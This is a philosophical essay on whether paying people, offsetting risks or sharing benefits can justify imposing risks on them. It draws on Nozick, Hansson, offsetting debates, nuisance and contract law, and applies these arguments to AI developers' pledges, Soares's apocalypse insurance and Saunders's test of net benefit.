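
None of the pledges pays anyone for bearing a risk. On one view, if a developer did pay everyone it endangered enough to leave them no worse off, it would be permitted to impose the risk, because nobody would have a loss to complain about.

The case for the view starts with everyday risks such as driving. Anyone who drives to work exposes pedestrians and other drivers to a small chance of death, and hardly any of them have agreed to it. The driver couldn't ask them because he doesn't know whom he will pass. Nobody could drive or run a railway if every risk required consent. But if people owed nothing for the risks they imposed, a pedestrian whose leg was broken would bear the loss for the sake of the driver's convenience.

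Compensation avoids both results. Suppose a delivery firm makes $500,000 a year before paying for accidents, and its vans do $100,000 of harm. If it has to pay for the harm, it still makes $400,000 and its victims are no worse off. If the vans did $600,000 of harm, the firm would have to close, and it should, because it would be destroying more than it produced.

The compensation view requires more of the firm than a comparison of costs and benefits does, because the advantage must reach the person who bears the harm. Calabresi and Melamed define economic efficiency by whether the people who gain from a change could compensate the people who lose, even if no money changes hands. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that if we simply add up expected gains and losses, a large enough advantage to one person can justify any disadvantage to another.

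### Why forbid anything that people pay for?

The American philosopher Robert Nozick examined the view in "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk," a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). As a libertarian, he held that people's rights strictly limit what anyone, including a government, may do to them. He pictured those rights as a boundary around each person and asked whether others may cross it if they compensate that person.

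Nozick defines full compensation as an amount that leaves the victim, in his own judgment, no worse off than he would have been without the crossing, assuming he took reasonable steps to limit his loss. A society forbids an act, in his sense, if it imposes a penalty on top of compensation. So he is asking, in effect, when a society should fine people as well as make them pay for the damage.

One reason for a penalty is that people often get away with it. Let *G* be the gain from crossing a boundary, *p* the chance of being caught, *C* the compensation due, *D* the distress of arrest and trial, and *E* the cost of the investigation, which the culprit must also cover. Deterrence looks unlikely whenever

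*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*.

Suppose someone gains $1,000 by damaging a neighbour's property. If he is caught, he forfeits the gain, pays the $1,000 he owes for the damage, and bears another $500 in distress and costs. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, he expects to gain $750 and lose $375, so only an additional penalty of more than $1,500 would deter him. But this justifies penalties only for people who hide or refuse to pay, because someone who causes damage openly and pays for it in full isn't evading anything.

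Nozick's next argument does apply to people who pay in full. Suppose a film company would pay up to $10,000 to use a family's garden for a day, and the family would accept anything from $2,000. If the company may use the garden without permission and pay full compensation afterwards, it owes $2,000 and keeps the whole $8,000 gain. If it had needed permission, the family might have got $6,000. Nozick had no theory of the fair price, but he saw no reason why the whole gain should always go to the person who crosses the boundary.

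The company could instead owe what he calls market compensation, the price the two sides would have agreed on beforehand. But the only reliable way to discover that price is to negotiate, and negotiating means asking for permission. The gap between market and full compensation also grows with the profits at stake. If AI turned out to be as valuable as its developers hope, full compensation could leave them with nearly all the gain.

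### The argument from fear

Nozick thought his argument about fear was the most interesting. A man hears that someone slipped outside a house, broke an arm and collected $2,000, and he thinks the money is well worth a broken arm. Then a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises him $2,000 if it happens. The man will probably spend the month jumping at noises behind him. An extra $500 wouldn't calm him, because people fear the painful part of a bargain even when they like the bargain as a whole.

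An attacker could compensate his victim for the month of dread as well as for the arm. But if the law allowed assault at a price, everyone would be afraid, including the many people who were never attacked. No particular attacker would have caused their fear, so none would owe them anything for it. Nozick concludes that a society may forbid acts that people would fear even if they were certain of full compensation. By contrast, someone who knew that a stranger might take his car next month, and would compensate him for every inconvenience, would not worry much.

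He also considers whether money could solve the problem. Attackers might pay their victims at once and bribe them to keep quiet, but people who knew they lived under such a system would have no way to estimate their own chances of being attacked. Or an attacker might announce his plans and pay everyone the announcement frightened, which almost nobody could afford.

Nozick admitted that fear might not be a deep explanation. People who grew up among random assaults might get used to them, and the argument would then lose its force even though the assaults were just as harmful. The argument also barely applies to dangers that people have never heard of. But he had other reasons to doubt that payment is enough. Letting people cross others' boundaries as long as they pay treats those others as means to someone else's ends and lets strangers upset their plans. Some injuries may be impossible to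 compensate, and the person who causes an injury may not have the money.

Nozick would not forbid every boundary crossing to which the victim hasn't agreed, because consent is sometimes impossible to get, or costs more to get than even a very valuable act is worth. He would allow an act without consent if the victim is compensated, the benefits are great, the act causes no general fear, and prior agreement is impossible or very costly. This is much narrower than the view that anyone may do anything he can pay for. Nozick conceded that somebody has to judge when the benefits are great enough, and that he had no precise principle for doing so.

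### Three ways to treat a risky act

The discussion so far assumes that the boundary crossing is certain to happen. A risky act may never harm anyone, and Nozick could not say how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it violates no one's rights. One idea is to set a limit on the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. But in the natural rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates a right, so the size of a harm can't be used to fix the limit. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights have not got beyond sketches.

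Nozick set out three options. Suppose a quarry's blasting gives each of 1,000 villagers a one-in-1,000 chance of an injury that $100,000 would fully compensate.

| Option | What happens to the quarry | What a villager receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition | It faces punishment for blasting, even if it hurts no one | Safety from the blasting |
| Payment for harm | It may blast, and pays for each injury | $100,000 if hurt, otherwise nothing |
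| Payment for exposure | It may blast, and pays for each risk | At least $100, hurt or not |

The villagers can convert either kind of payment into the other. If the quarry pays everyone $100, they can pool the $100,000 and give it to whoever gets hurt. If it pays only for injuries, a villager can sell his right to any future payment for less than $100 to a company that buys many such rights.

Death is the hardest case, because a villager who dies can't receive compensation. Paying his estate does him no good, although he could sell the right to that payment while he is alive. Nozick therefore suggests that if nothing can compensate for death, the next best thing may be to pay everyone who faces the risk.

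Nozick thought paying people for being exposed to a risk was the fairest way to permit it, but enormously cumbersome, since someone would have to measure each risk and send out the money. Small harms to many people cause similar trouble. A polluter who imposes a 20-cent cost on every American does about $68 million of harm at today's population, but nobody would sue over 20 cents. Nozick suggested letting law firms sue on behalf of the whole public and keep whatever people didn't claim.

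The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed a simpler arrangement, which Nozick discusses. People would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death without payment, because each would gain the same freedom. This suits driving well, but it is less fair to a child who dies in a road accident before ever imposing a comparable risk on anyone.

### What society owes the people it stops

Compensation works only if the person who causes the harm can pay. Nozick was reluctant to forbid all risks that people can't afford to compensate, because so many actions put others at some risk that a society with such a rule would hardly be free. The rule would also stop people who would never have hurt anyone. A driver with epilepsy, for example, might never have an accident.

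His solution was that people who forbid the driver to drive for their own safety must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to someone whom they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who wants to use an unusually dangerous process. Nearly everyone drives, so a person who loses the right to drive is at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable option isn't disadvantaged in this way if he still has other ways to earn a living.

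Even the epileptic driver can't demand as much as his neighbours would pay to keep him off the road. Someone who pays another person not to harm him is no better off than if that person didn't exist, and Nozick compares such a bargain to blackmail. On this principle, a government that stopped an AI company from training a dangerous model would owe the company nothing for its lost profit, provided it had other business.

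Nozick called the principle "somewhat fuzzy" and used it later in the book to argue that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026) contends in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that this argument fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, the reasons for restricting paid crossings can still hold, since they don't depend on how states come about.

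### Hansson's fair system of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defends a stronger right. He holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which applies unless something overrides it. Instead of payment, his condition for overriding the right is that the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

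Ordinary driving seems to be a roughly equitable system of risk, since someone who never drives still eats food that lorries deliver and can call an ambulance. But drivers don't pay that person for the risk, so driving fails a rule that requires payment for each exposure. Suppose instead that a country puts all its hazardous plants next to one poor town and pays every resident $500 a year, which the residents think is worth the danger. This arrangement includes a payment for each exposure, but it is hard to call it equitable when one town bears all the danger and everyone else enjoys the products.

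Setting a payment for exposure also requires an estimate of the risk. Hansson's overview *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger. A payment based only on the experts' estimate would not compensate for that part.

The condition is easy to stretch because it does not specify how large a "system" is. An AI developer could say that its work belongs to the system of technological progress, which has made almost everyone alive better off. If that were enough, the condition would permit nearly any new technology. But if the system is only the development of the most powerful AI models, a few companies impose the danger, and most of the people exposed to it can't impose a similar danger in return.

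Benefit-sharing pledges fit Hansson's condition better than they fit the compensation view, since he cares whether the people at risk share in the gains. But to meet his condition, each person's share has to outweigh that person's risk. OpenAI's proposed stake for the US government, for example, would not directly benefit people in other countries, who would face the same catastrophe.

### Offsetting a risk

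Compensation gives people something else in return for a risk, while offsetting lowers other risks to the same people so they face no more danger overall than before. Carbon offsets are a familiar example. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) says that an average American could offset a year's emissions of 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide for $210, or $15 a tonne, but it rejects the conclusion that this is morally the same as not emitting at all.

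The philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity argue in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022) that a harmful act and an offset, taken together, are sometimes, but not always, permissible when the harmful act alone would not be. In their cases, which Brian Berkey sets out with numbers in his reply, *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, a man goes boating on a river and his boat releases 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream. "Expected" here means the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes as the standard technical sense of risk in many disciplines. If the town had 10,000 people, each might face an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying from cancer.

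In the simplest case, the man also runs a machine that removes 100 units of the toxin from the river. The townspeople face the same risk as if he had stayed at home, and Barry and Cullity judge that he has done nothing wrong.

Suppose instead that the townspeople had already hired him to remove 100 units. He owes them that work anyway, so the right comparison is with cleaning the river and not boating on it. Compared with that, his boating adds one expected death.

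In the disputed case, the man's neighbour Ned is about to go boating and release 100 units himself. The man pays Ned to stay at home, then goes boating in his place. The river ends up no dirtier than it would have been, but Barry and Cullity still judge the trip impermissible. They distinguish removing a pollutant, which they call sequestering, from preventing someone else's pollution, which they call forestalling. Planting trees sequesters carbon, while supplying families with cleaner cooking stoves forestalls emissions. They hold that, in general, only sequestering can make up for one's own pollution.

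Berkey agrees about Ned if no machine is available, because the man would be using Ned's wrongful plan as an excuse to do the same wrong himself. But Berkey thinks the general rule goes too far. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, extraction costs $1 a unit, and Ned will stay home for $50.

| The man's choice | Cost | Toxin left in the river | Expected deaths | If forestalling earns no credit | Berkey's rule |
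| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extract 100 units | $100 | 1,100 | 11 | Permitted | Not permitted |
| Pay Ned to stay at home | $50 | 1,100 | 11 | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Pay Ned and extract 50 units | $100 | 1,050 | 10.5 | Not permitted | Required if he goes boating |

The last choice costs the man no more than the first and is better for the town. The town is even better off than if he had stayed at home, because Ned would then have gone boating. A rule that permits the first choice but forbids the last is hard to defend to the people downstream, and Berkey seems right on this point. Berkey's own rule is that the man must spend at least what full sequestering would cost, in whatever way reduces the risk most.

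This could be expensive for carbon emitters. Berkey argues that offsets are cheap largely because so few people buy them, and that nobody should benefit from other people's failure to do what they should. If universal offsetting raised the price from $15 a tonne to, say, $150, the average American would owe $2,100 a year.

### Whether the same people are protected

Orri Stefánsson, another philosopher, objects that offsets may protect different people from those the emissions harm. If so, the emitter still fails in a duty to particular people. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, reply that changing who suffers is different from worsening anyone's prospects. They defend this reply with a lottery in *Another Shake of the Bag*. Suppose a bag holds one ball for each of 100 people, and the person whose ball is drawn will suffer harm. Shaking the bag again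 before the draw may well change who suffers, but each person's chance of harm is still one in 100.

The lottery works because the shake treats everyone alike. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) suggests that real offsets may not, because the delay before an offset takes effect can increase the risk. A newly planted tree takes decades to absorb much carbon, so someone who is 80 today may never benefit from it.

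*Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues that if offsetting protects even some of the people to whom an emitter owes a duty, he has a stronger moral reason to offset than to give to charities that do more good for the money. Berkey allows an exception in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*. He argues that if the people someone has wrongly put at risk are unjustly well off, their claim to compensation is weaker, and the money might do more good fighting malaria in poor countries. This exception would not excuse an AI developer who risks a global catastrophe, because the catastrophe would also threaten the people at risk of malaria.

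Safety spending is the nearest thing to an offset that an AI developer can offer, but it doesn't count as one if the developer already owes the public that work. Some developers also say that if they stopped, less careful rivals would build the same systems. This resembles paying Ned to stay at home, except that the rivals are still building, so the developer has prevented nothing unless its presence makes them slower or more careful.

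### Soares's apocalypse insurance

In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the compensation view to criticise AI developers. He starts with ordinary liability insurance. Suppose 100 people have $1 million each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 million of damage. None of them could pay for the damage alone, but if each puts $100,000 into a pool, it holds $10 million, enough for the one accident they should expect. Soares regards taking such a risk without cover as a form of theft, because the person taking it keeps any gains and leaves others with any losses.

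Ordinary insurance is no use against a disaster that kills everyone. Nobody would be left to claim, so an insurer could sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares therefore wants developers to pay everyone they endanger, directly and in advance, and to pay more for more reckless behaviour. Although its name suggests insurance, the scheme is a payment for exposure to risk, which is the third of Nozick's options.

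Soares's scheme also lacks one of the main benefits of insurance. Insurers have to pay for their customers' accidents, and a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI explains that they gain directly when customers become safer, so they pay for safety training and fit cars with devices that track how people drive. Nobody has that incentive under the scheme, so someone else would have to inspect the developers and raise the charge for any that became careless.

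Taken strictly, the argument forbids any activity whose risk nobody can afford to compensate. A developer may endanger people only if it pays each of them a sum that person would accept. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, divided among roughly 8.2 billion people, comes to about $183 each. Many people would refuse that for a serious chance of death, and a commenter on Soares's post notes that even one rich person could make a company uninsurable. The developer could also offer a share of its future profits, but those would be worthless if the disaster happened. The rule therefore bars the developer from going ahead, even though it contains no explicit ban.

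Soares would not mind this result, since he does not expect any country to adopt his scheme and wants governments to enforce an international halt to AI development. Similarly, in Nozick's example, the neighbours may stop the manufacturer's dangerous process without owing him anything.

But the rule would shut down much more than AI if it were applied everywhere. Another commenter on the post notes that insurance contracts routinely exclude war and nuclear accidents. Many countries also cap what nuclear plant operators must pay after an accident, so a strict rule would presumably close the plants too. Soares accepts that some costs are too small to be worth collecting. To permit nuclear power and forbid AI, he would need to say how much uncovered risk is too much, and Nozick had already failed to find that threshold.

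Libertarians have another reason to hesitate. A sympathetic commenter on the post complains that charging people for harm they have not yet caused gives lawmakers discretion they could use against many harmless activities. This is a fair worry about any system that charges for risk. It applies less to a system that charges only after harm occurs, but such a system could not deal with a disaster that leaves nobody to collect compensation.

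Developers might also try to compensate people with something other than money. One commenter on the post asks whether people would accept a 16 per cent risk of death within ten years in return for a better chance of living for more than 1,000 years in good health. Some people probably would and others might refuse, but a single AI system would impose the risk on both groups.

### The person who would have refused

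If the quarry described earlier pays every villager $300, Anna gets more than the $100 she would have accepted, so she has little to complain about unless she wanted a larger share of the profits. Ben would have needed $1,000 to be no worse off, so the quarry still owes him $700. Clara would have refused any sum.

By Nozick's definition, no payment fully compensates Clara, because none would leave her as well off, in her own judgment, as she was without the blasting. If permission requires full compensation, the quarry does not have permission. A court could make her accept the $300 anyway, as in *Boomer*, but she would still have a complaint. If compensation depends on each victim's own preferences, one person like Clara can stop the quarry, and the view comes close to requiring consent. Defenders of the view can avoid this only by using an outside standard, and the payment may then leave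 some people worse off in their own judgment.

Compensation can leave people no worse off even when they would have refused the risk. Say a neighbour borrows your car while you are away, though you would have said no, and returns it clean, with a full tank and $500 on the seat. When you get back, you would rather have the $500 than an untouched car, but you can still object that it was your car and he should have asked. The money makes up for the loss, but not for his making a decision that was yours.

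This second complaint matters less if nobody could have asked for consent. A pedestrian can hardly blame a driver for not asking him first, and an AI developer might argue that it could not have asked eight billion people either. But Nozick excused the lack of prior consent only for acts that cause no general fear, and AI developers' leaders have told the public that this technology could be catastrophic.

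## The view that permission is settled before any payment

Many people would answer the compensation view by saying that money makes up for what someone did but doesn't affect whether he had a right to do it. A careless driver who pays for the car he wrecked was still careless. If a guest knocks over a vase through no fault of his own and offers to replace it, his offer doesn't mean he did wrong. On this view, people should first weigh the reasons for and against imposing a risk to decide whether someone may do so, and work out who owes what afterwards.

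On this view, paying for wrong conduct leaves it wrong, while someone who benefits from permissible conduct may still owe money to whoever bore the loss. AI developers could be in either situation, depending on whether anything justifies the danger they create.

### Indulgences for polluters

The philosopher Robert Goodin's *Selling Environmental Indulgences* (1994) compares pollution charges with the medieval church's sale of indulgences. An indulgence was supposed to shorten the punishment a sinner still faced after confessing and being forgiven, so officially it gave nobody permission to sin. Some buyers treated it as permission anyway. In one story about Johann Tetzel, the preacher whose sales provoked Martin Luther, a nobleman buys an indulgence for a future sin and then commits it by robbing Tetzel on the road.

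*Ethics of Tradeable Pollution Rights* (Beder, 1996), drawing on a version that Goodin wrote in 1992, compares selling pollution rights to selling indulgences. It first argues that a government selling the right to destroy nature is selling something it doesn't own, as the church did when it sold God's forgiveness. *Selling Environmental Indulgences* starts from economists' observation that nobody owns clean air, the ozone layer or the climate, so there is nobody to buy permission from to damage them. One answer is that a permit need not transfer ownership. A city can let residents park on a street without giving them the street, and Heutel and Kelleher (2024), in *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing*, report a similar proposal for carbon, in which the global community would grant rights to use the atmosphere.

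Goodin also objects to selling some things even when the seller owns them. In his view, a hospital's willingness to outbid everyone else is not a good reason to let it run an incinerator, though there may be other good reasons. He expects people to resent breathing air whose quality depends on somebody else's "unwarranted riches".

His third argument, that a charge seems to turn a wrong into a right, matters most here. Unlike a fine, a charge makes the pollution look official, and a permit that runs year after year strengthens the impression that the pollution was never wrong. Heutel and Kelleher explain that Goodin distinguished two claims an economist might make for such a charge. The bolder claim is that the remaining pollution is "not merely all right, but actually right", because any further reduction would cost more than it saved, as with the factory that stops at 10 tonnes a day. The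 more modest claim is that the remaining pollution is only tolerable, because society has chosen a limit for other reasons and uses the charge as a cheap way to keep factories within it. According to *Ethics of Tradeable Pollution Rights*, regulators usually take the second approach, raising or lowering the charge until polluters meet the standard, so the charge rarely equals the cost of the damage.

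Goodin next objects to giving some people exemptions that not everyone could have. A river may be able to absorb waste from five careless factories but not fifty, and a charge allocates that capacity to whoever will pay. He sees an unspoken assumption that "we ought to make sure that all those slots are taken", although the river would be cleaner if none were. Caney and Hepburn (2011) reply in *Carbon Trading* that how objectionable such a scheme is depends heavily on whether it allocates the exemptions fairly.

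Finally, Goodin asks whom the pollution wrongs. Paying people can't right a wrong done to nature. Payment makes more sense if the pollution wrongs the people who share the river, although clean water may add something to their lives that they can't buy elsewhere. Governments also seldom spend the proceeds of pollution charges on repairing the damage.

Other writers reject most of these objections. Beckerman and Pasek (2003) call them invalid in *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution*, whose abstract mentions "environmental indulgencies". Caney and Hepburn conclude that only the objections about unfair distribution hold up. Heutel and Kelleher suggest that people who pay the charge have done their civic duty if the policy as a whole is effective and just.

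Goodin's third argument assumes that the pollution was wrong before anyone put a price on it. That is true of dumping poison into a river but not of breathing out carbon dioxide, so the argument can't establish that any particular conduct is wrong. But if the conduct is wrong for some other reason, charging for it gives no reason to change that judgment, and the replies don't refute this part of his case.

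Voluntary payments may seem to escape the comparison because nobody is selling anything. *Uncommon Goods* (2010), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that this makes people too relaxed about voluntary carbon offsets. It holds that environmentalism also protects the value of being the kind of person who lives well in relation to nature, which the usual objections to pollution markets overlook. But this criticizes the payer's character, and someone of poor character can still be within their rights.

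### Why the cement plant stayed open

In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, the neighbours won a ruling that the cement plant's dust was a nuisance, which is a legal wrong, but they still couldn't make it stop. Bergan (1970) wrote for the four-judge majority.

New York's courts had long followed a stricter rule, under which a substantial wrong had to end even if compensation would cost little. In an earlier case, a pulp mill that had cost more than $1 million polluted a stream and did about $100 of damage a year to a farmer downstream. The court ordered the mill to stop polluting, although stopping would cost far more than the farmer was losing.

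The lower courts in *Boomer* refused to order the cement plant to stop and left the neighbours to sue again whenever they suffered new damage. The state's highest court thought this broke the old rule, but none of the five judges who decided the case wanted to close the plant at once. They considered either giving the company a deadline, perhaps 18 months, to control the dust, or letting the plant run if the company paid the seven plaintiffs for all the damage, past and future.

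The majority chose payment. A solution to the dust problem depended on research by the whole cement industry, which one company could not speed up. The company would probably ask for more time when the 18 months ran out, and the threat of closure would also pressure it to buy off the neighbours. The majority expected that paying damages would encourage cement companies to look for cleaner methods. They did not think it was a court's job to set air pollution policy in a private lawsuit, and public health agencies remained free to act against the plant.

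Legally, the money paid for a "servitude", a lasting right over someone else's land, like a right of way. The servitude bound later owners too, so a family who bought one of the houses ten years afterwards could not sue over the same dust.

Judge Jasen called this "licensing a continuing wrong" and would have set the 18-month deadline. He expected the company to lose its incentive to reduce the dust once it had paid. The company had started production in 1962 knowing that the neighbours were there. He also pointed out that New York's constitution lets the state take private property for public use if it compensates the owner, but doesn't mention taking property for a private company's benefit.

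*Boomer* is awkward for the view that permission comes before payment, because the plant's legal permission depended on the money. The order to stop would lapse only when the company paid. Jasen's phrase makes sense only if conduct can be lawful and still wrong. That is a reasonable belief, but he then needs a reason outside nuisance law to think emitting the dust was wrong. The danger to public health gave him a good one. Air pollution contributes to lung cancer and bronchitis, and the $185,000 covered only the loss to seven owners' property.

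### Paying to break a promise

Holmes also applied his bad man's outlook to contracts. He wrote that a duty to keep a contract means a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it, "and nothing else". Courts in English-speaking countries do usually order people who break a contract to pay for the loss rather than to perform what they promised.

Suppose a caterer agrees to cook for a wedding for $5,000, and a company then offers him $9,000 for the same day. He takes the company's offer, the couple hire another caterer for $6,000, and he pays them the extra $1,000. The couple still spend $5,000, and he is $3,000 better off than if he had kept his word. Economists call this an efficient breach.

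Seana Shiffrin, an American philosopher and law professor, argued in "The Divergence of Contract and Promise" (2007) that the caterer has still wronged the couple. He promised to cook, and he can't replace that promise with money unless they agree. Shiffrin accepted that the law need not enforce every moral duty, but she thought it shouldn't make being a decent person harder, as it might if its rules rested on the idea that breaking a promise is fine as long as you pay.

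The economist Steven Shavell had defended many such breaches a year earlier. He argued that contracts can't provide for every circumstance, and that a breach isn't immoral if both sides would have agreed to excuse it had they thought about it beforehand. This is plausible for a delivery of printer paper, where the buyer doesn't mind whether they get the paper or its price, but much less plausible for a wedding. Where Shavell is right, the breach is acceptable because both sides would have agreed to it, with the payment as just one of the terms.

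### The hiker in the cabin and the ship at the dock

Joel Feinberg, who explained punishment as an expression of condemnation, also described a case in which someone should pay but should not be condemned. In "Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life" (1978), a backpacker is caught in a blizzard high in the mountains. He breaks a window to get into a locked cabin and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the backpacker was justified in doing all this but still owed the owner compensation.

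O'Brien (1910), in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co*, reached the same result for a steamship. The *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, in November 1905 when a storm came up. By the time the crew had finished, the wind was blowing at 50 miles an hour. They signalled for a tug, but none could come, so they kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing each rope as it wore through or snapped, sometimes with a stronger one. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, and a jury put the damage at $500.

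O'Brien held that the ship's owner had to pay the $500 even though the crew had shown good judgment, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. If the storm had torn the ship loose and driven it into the dock without any carelessness by the crew, the ship's owner would have owed nothing. O'Brien compared the crew to a starving man who takes food. He may be guiltless, but he should pay for it when he can.

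Judge Lewis, one of two dissenters, argued that the ship was at the dock lawfully and that people who rent out a dock accept the risk of storms. He read the majority as conceding that the ship's owner would have owed nothing if the original ropes had held, and he saw no reason why replacing them should make the owner liable for $500. He was right that the change of ropes shouldn't matter, and the majority would have done better to say that the crew chose to stay at the dock with either set.

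The crew's permission was more than an excuse for the damage, because it also limited what the dock's owner could do. O'Brien cited a Vermont case in which a boat tied up at a private dock during a storm without the owner's consent, and the owner's representative cast it off. The boat drifted ashore, and the court held the dock's owner responsible for the damage to the boat. So an owner can't turn away a boat in danger, even though he can expect payment if it damages the dock.

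One way to find out whether a payment creates a permission is to suppose that the person has no money.

| What the hiker does | If he can pay | If he cannot pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks into the cabin to survive a blizzard | Permissible | Permissible, and he has a debt |
| Breaks into it on a sunny day to save himself a walk | Wrong | Wrong |
| Rents it from the owner for a weekend | Permissible | Not permissible unless the owner lets him stay free |

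His money affects whether he may go in only in the rental case, because there the owner has agreed to the price.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American moral philosopher, introduced the terms usually used to describe the blizzard case. A person *infringes* a right if he does something the holder has a right that he not do. He *violates* the right if infringing it is also wrong. The hiker infringes the owner's right to keep people out of the cabin but doesn't violate it. Since the owner still has that right during the storm, the hiker should take only what he needs, leave a note, and pay for the furniture.

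Some philosophers, including John Oberdiek, would say instead that the owner's right has an exception for emergencies, so the hiker doesn't infringe it. Thomson found it hard to see why the hiker would then owe anything. One possible answer is that he gained at the owner's expense, which can create a debt even if he infringed no right. O'Brien's remark that the crew saved the ship at the dock's expense fits either account. Both sides agree that the hiker may go in and that he should pay, so the view that permission comes before payment doesn't depend on which side is right.

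### Whether wrongs stay wrong when someone pays

In *Markets Without Limits* (2016), Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski defend the related principle that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. They agree that nobody should sell child pornography, for example, but only because nobody should have it at all. They allow exceptions in special cases, such as when someone has promised not to sell a gift.

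Brennan and Jaworski are mainly concerned with people who receive money, whereas an AI developer with a pledge would be paying it. Applying their view to the developer also requires the converse of their principle, that what is wrong for free always stays wrong when someone pays. If the converse is true, no pledge can make a forbidden risk permissible. But it doesn't follow from the original principle, so it needs its own defence.

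Payment clearly makes no difference to whether some conduct is permissible. Murder is wrong whether or not the killer is paid, and it is still wrong if he compensates the victim's family.

By contrast, camping in a farmer's field is wrong without his agreement. An offer of $20 may persuade him to agree, but he could also have agreed for nothing, so his agreement makes the camping permissible and the money is just his reason for giving it.

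A government that takes a house to build a road is a better counterexample, because the owner may never agree. O'Brien noted that public necessity may require such a taking, but that American law then requires compensation. The government wrongs the owner if it takes the house without paying, but most people think it acts properly if it pays a fair price. Consent can't explain the difference, because the owner didn't consent in either case.

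Unlike the hiker in the blizzard, the government has time to pay before it acts. A hiker with no money shouldn't have to freeze, but a government that can't afford the house can leave the road unbuilt. So the converse fails when conduct is wrong only because someone hasn't agreed to it, or only because they would bear a burden for other people's benefit. It holds when the conduct would still be wrong even if that person had agreed and been compensated.

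### When benefits justify a risk

William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years before he resigned, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that nobody should impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". His test does not take payment into account. A developer would have to set out the risks to the rest of society as rigorously as the benefits and submit the case to independent reviewers. The benefits should also exceed the harms by a wide margin, because the estimates could be badly wrong. Saunders thinks a ratio of 10 to 1 might be enough if the developer is confident that it hasn't made a tenfold mistake, but 1.1 to 1 would not be.

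Saunders also ranks the evidence. Mathematical proof would be best but is out of reach for AI. Precise theory comes next, followed by a safety argument that the scientific community broadly accepts and that is backed by testing. Patching only the dangerous behaviour a developer has already seen ranks near the bottom, and he considers it unacceptable where the risk is catastrophic. "Vibes", the general feeling that the system is probably fine, come last.

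If a system had a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, the expected deaths would be 8.2 million, and a tenfold margin would require it to save 82 million lives. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year, so a system certain to cure it would reach that number in under nine years, while one with a one-in-ten chance of curing it would need more than 80. This rough calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and including them would make extinction look far worse.

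The margin alone might therefore permit more than Saunders would like. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Saunders says that a one-in-1,000 chance of that would likely have been too high. But the test offered nothing like a cure for cancer, so we can't infer from this what he would say about the system in the example.

Saunders also explains why he would not rely on liability after the event. When California was debating SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, Anthropic wrote that a liability-only approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in at their own peril. Saunders objects that they would endanger other people too. He expects the first AI catastrophe to come from a developer that miscalculated the risk or didn't believe in it, rather than one that worked out it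 would escape liability. Damages alone won't deter a developer that thinks the chance of disaster is zero, because it expects to pay nothing, however large the damages would be.

If the expected benefits do justify the risk, an AI developer is in a similar position to the crew of the *Reynolds*. It is permitted to go ahead but may owe something to the people it endangers. But the ship's owner owed money only for actual damage to the dock. A pledge that pays out whether or not anyone is harmed is therefore a debt only if exposing people to a risk in itself infringes their rights, a question Nozick could not settle. Otherwise it is a gift. A debt must also be paid to the people who are owed it. If the shipping company had given $500 to a sailors' hospital, it would still have owed $500 to the dock's owners. The companies and founders behind the current pledges mostly choose the recipients themselves,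 as people usually do with gifts.

The crew also had a better excuse than most developers. They did not cause the storm, and they called for a tug before they used someone else's dock to save the ship. Developers that say they must build dangerous systems before a worse rival does are partly responsible for the race they describe. Saunders proposes that a company in such a race write down its conditions for stopping, check how close its rivals really are, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. A developer that has done none of this is like a captain who used the dock without first calling for a tug.

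If nothing justifies the risk, a pledge is at most an attempt to make amends. People who make amends normally admit what they did and stop doing it. A driver who hits a pedestrian, sends him expensive flowers and keeps speeding down the same street has not made amends. The companies don't describe their pledges as amends, and they are still building the AI systems that create the risk.

### When the payment is part of the plan

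The example of the government that takes a house suggests the best reply to this view. Whether an act is justified depends partly on who gains and who loses by it, and a payment changes who gains and loses.

Suppose a city can build a dam that will bring its residents $10 million and ruin farms worth $4 million. If the farmers get nothing, they lose their living so that the city can have cheaper electricity. If the city pays them $5 million, it is still $5 million ahead, and the farmers are $1 million better off. Someone could reasonably oppose the dam without the payment and support it with the payment, even though it floods the same valley either way.

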